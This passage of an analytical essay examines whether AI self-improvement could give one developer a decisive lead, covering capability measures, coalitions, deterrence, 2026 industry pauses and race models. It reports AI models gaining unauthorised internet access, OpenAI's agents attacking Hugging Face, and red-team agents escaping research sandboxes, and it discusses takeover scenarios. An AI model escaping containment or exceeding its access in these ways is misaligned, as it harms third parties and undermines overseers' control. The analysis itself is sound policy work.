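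Ord points out that even if we agreed on which of two AI systems was more intelligent, we would still have to decide how to put numbers on their intelligence. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.3 is about 5 per cent higher than Qwen3.7-Max's 153.2, but Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes GPT-5.5 Pro about 3,300 times as capable. Neither figure measures how much more work GPT-5.5 Pro can do.

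The test for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't have this problem, because its result doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If we multiplied every score by ten, each point would add a tenth as much to research effort, but each gain in algorithmic efficiency would add ten times as many points, so the strength of the loop would still be about 0.59.

The choice of scale could matter for policy. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which requires a way to measure the excess. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Researchers also often report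 the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity would still require a choice between a ratio and a difference.

One reply is that some important quantities do have natural units, such as the cost of a task, the number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run, or the share of tasks that AI completes. If one developer can run 100,000 AI researchers and its rival can run 90,500, it makes sense to compare those numbers directly rather than their logarithms.

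Even so, we can't judge from natural units alone how much an advantage matters. Suppose one company's AI gets 99 per cent of steps right and another's gets 99.9 per cent, a difference of less than one percentage point. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first AI completes the job 37 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. So we have to know what a developer wants to do with its AI before we can say how far ahead it is. Measuring the lead in time avoids this problem, provided different scales rank the models in the same order, but the value of a month still depends on how fast everyone is progressing.

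### Better research without broader ability

AI can speed up AI research without being good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop. If better algorithms make AI better at finding algorithms, the loop can accelerate even if the same AI is no better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

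To find out whether broad capability accelerates too, we need to know how much of each gain in efficiency reaches it:

growth of broad capability = pass-through × growth of efficiency

The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Growth in broad capability speeds up only if the growth rate of efficiency rises faster than the pass-through falls.

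In the earlier case where r is 1.2, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 7 per cent with each doubling. If the pass-through also falls by 13 per cent with each doubling, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7 per cent. After ten doublings, broad capability is growing half as fast as at the start, even though efficiency is growing twice as fast.

The pass-through could fall because some skills are much easier to train than others. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Where nobody can write such a check, performance may level off, so even an AI with unlimited effective compute might be worse than people at some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It could bring new materials from computational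 chemistry and solutions to old problems in mathematics, while messier fields progress slowly.

Business surveys are consistent with a gap between the two kinds of capability. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. But this isn't strong evidence that AI lacks broad ability, because firms could be slow to adopt AI that would already help them.

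The main reply is that narrow progress can spill over to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from very few examples or how to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery could quickly help with tasks unrelated to the benchmark. If an acceleration produced such a discovery, the pass-through would jump after years of decline, and the early data on broad capability would have been misleading.

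A narrow lead could also be dangerous without any spillover, since cybersecurity is based on coding and mathematics. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Sotala's argument that an attacker needs only one ability that exceeds the defences applies to a skill like this.

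### Turning better AI into wealth or power

A lead in AI research changes the balance of power only after slower work, such as building and testing weapons, is done. Suppose a new weapon normally takes two years to design and eight to build and test, and AI speeds up only the design. If the leader designs ten times as fast as people do and a rival five times as fast, the leader finishes in 8.2 years and the rival in 8.4. The leader designs twice as fast as the rival but gets its weapon less than three months earlier.

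Turning better AI into money can be slow too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, consumers value AI chatbots at substantially more than the companies earn from them, so much of the benefit goes to users. They also argue that if progress still depends on more chips, even minor obstacles to releasing models will slow it by reducing the revenue that pays for those chips. Those obstacles may be growing. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. A developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, but can't sell it to customers. Data-centre construction also faces local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

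However, investors can provide money long before customers do. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). AI could also shorten building and testing, for example by directing factory workers. Some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, don't require a factory.

Institutions may also be slow to react. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid progress could give political elites a temporary jump in power that they could use to take control of institutions before regulators and legislatures caught up. In that case, the leading developer wouldn't need to transform the economy first. This is close to the scenario Kokotajlo described, in which a company takes over the American government from within.

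#### Coalitions

Followers could respond by working together. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of the world's AI chips and three rivals have 20 per cent each. If r is 0.8 and no developer copies another, the earlier formula for a chip advantage gives the leader a limit of 16 times each rival's efficiency. If the three rivals work as a single developer, they have 1.5 times the leader's chips, and the formula gives them a limit of about five times the leader's efficiency.

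The calculation shows that a coalition can reverse a large technical disadvantage, but it understates the difficulty. The members would have to share their best methods, and the leader could offer any one of them a better deal to leave. Kokotajlo expects a leader to treat suppliers such as ASML in much the same way. The limit would also take many years to approach. If r were well above 1, the leader might pull too far ahead before the coalition had formed.

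#### Deterrence

A weaker country with nuclear weapons might not need to catch up at all, as Winter-Levy's example of North Korea suggests. The country with better AI would have to stop every attack. If it can intercept 95 of a rival's 100 nuclear missiles, five still get through. Even a great improvement in its defences might therefore leave it almost as vulnerable to threats as before.

Davidson thinks a leader might eventually overcome such a deterrent. It could do so with near-perfect defences, but these would take years to build and test, and its rivals would probably notice. The leader might also be able to disable the weapons' command systems with a cyberattack, which could be much faster and harder to see coming. But a rival that feared either outcome might sabotage the leader's data centres, or threaten war, while its deterrent still worked. So the deterrent can affect the outcome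 even if it lasts only until the rivals have caught up or reached an agreement with the leader.

### When the leader slows down

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to slow down part of their work in 2026, whereas in the growth models a developer always goes as fast as it can.

| Developer | What it delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | One stage of training for models it planned to release | Two weeks | A security incident, and signs that a new model had dangerous hacking skills |
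| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | To slow recursive self-improvement |

The security incident that led to the August pause happened in July, when OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and that the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the models takes about 20 per cent as much computing as running them.

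During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

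Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* quotes Anthropic's plan to move pre-training from November to January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

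### What a pause costs

These decisions show that a leader doesn't always go as fast as it can, but not that it would give up a lead. Six weeks is slightly less than the time a typical model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI says its 11-day pause hurt its competitive position.

A pause reduces a leader's advantage more when research is faster. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and stops for six weeks while its rival continues. If efficiency triples every year, the leader's efficiency advantage falls from 1.4-fold to 1.3-fold. If progress is ten times as fast, the same pause reduces it from 39-fold to 11-fold. Self-improvement could therefore make leaders less willing to pause when they have more to check.

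A slowdown might also benefit the companies financially. UA.News cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that each new model costs more than the last, and that investors could see a path to profit more easily if the companies weren't putting billions into an endless race. If he is right, the pauses are not purely sacrifices for safety, though the financial motive might make them last longer.

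### How a race erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

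Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its safety level to just under 0.2, giving it roughly a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.2 to the second team, so it has no reason to race. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do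 better by cutting its precautions and overtaking.

The next table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in both columns. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information does too. A team that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. But secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement, which the formulas leave out.

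A large lead makes the leader more careful in this model, which complicates the case against large leads. Self-improvement that widened the gap could reduce the danger of a careless race but increase the danger that one developer dominates everyone else. The model measures the lead relative to what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If that gain were six months and the leader were seven weeks ahead, its lead would be about 0.27, and at an enmity of 1 it would accept a 73 per cent chance of disaster.

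Real developers have been more cautious than this, delaying training even with leads of only weeks or months. The model assumes a single race in which the winner determines everything, but a real company that causes a smaller accident can lose customers or face regulators, and it can compete again with its next AI model. Companies can also encourage each other to slow down. Amodei first publicly called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed one within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But a company gives up nothing by endorsing a slower pace until it has to delay a model while its rival releases one.

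### Making everyone wait

Amodei argues in his second essay, published on 30 November, that only a law can make every company comply. He proposes, among other measures, making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Regulators could extend the wait, and safety work would have limited exceptions.

Waiting periods would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. If a round of improvement takes three months, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait makes it about 15 per cent longer. A 90-day wait roughly doubles it, which could cancel a twofold speed-up like the one METR found. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

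OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to those that take less. The companies may not be able to arrange this among themselves, because competition law could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said where the boundary would be. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

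An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who have been about seven months behind on average. If a 90-day wait delayed each American model by the full 90 days and Chinese progress continued at the same pace, the lead would be gone after three models. But if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, delaying those models would slow them too.
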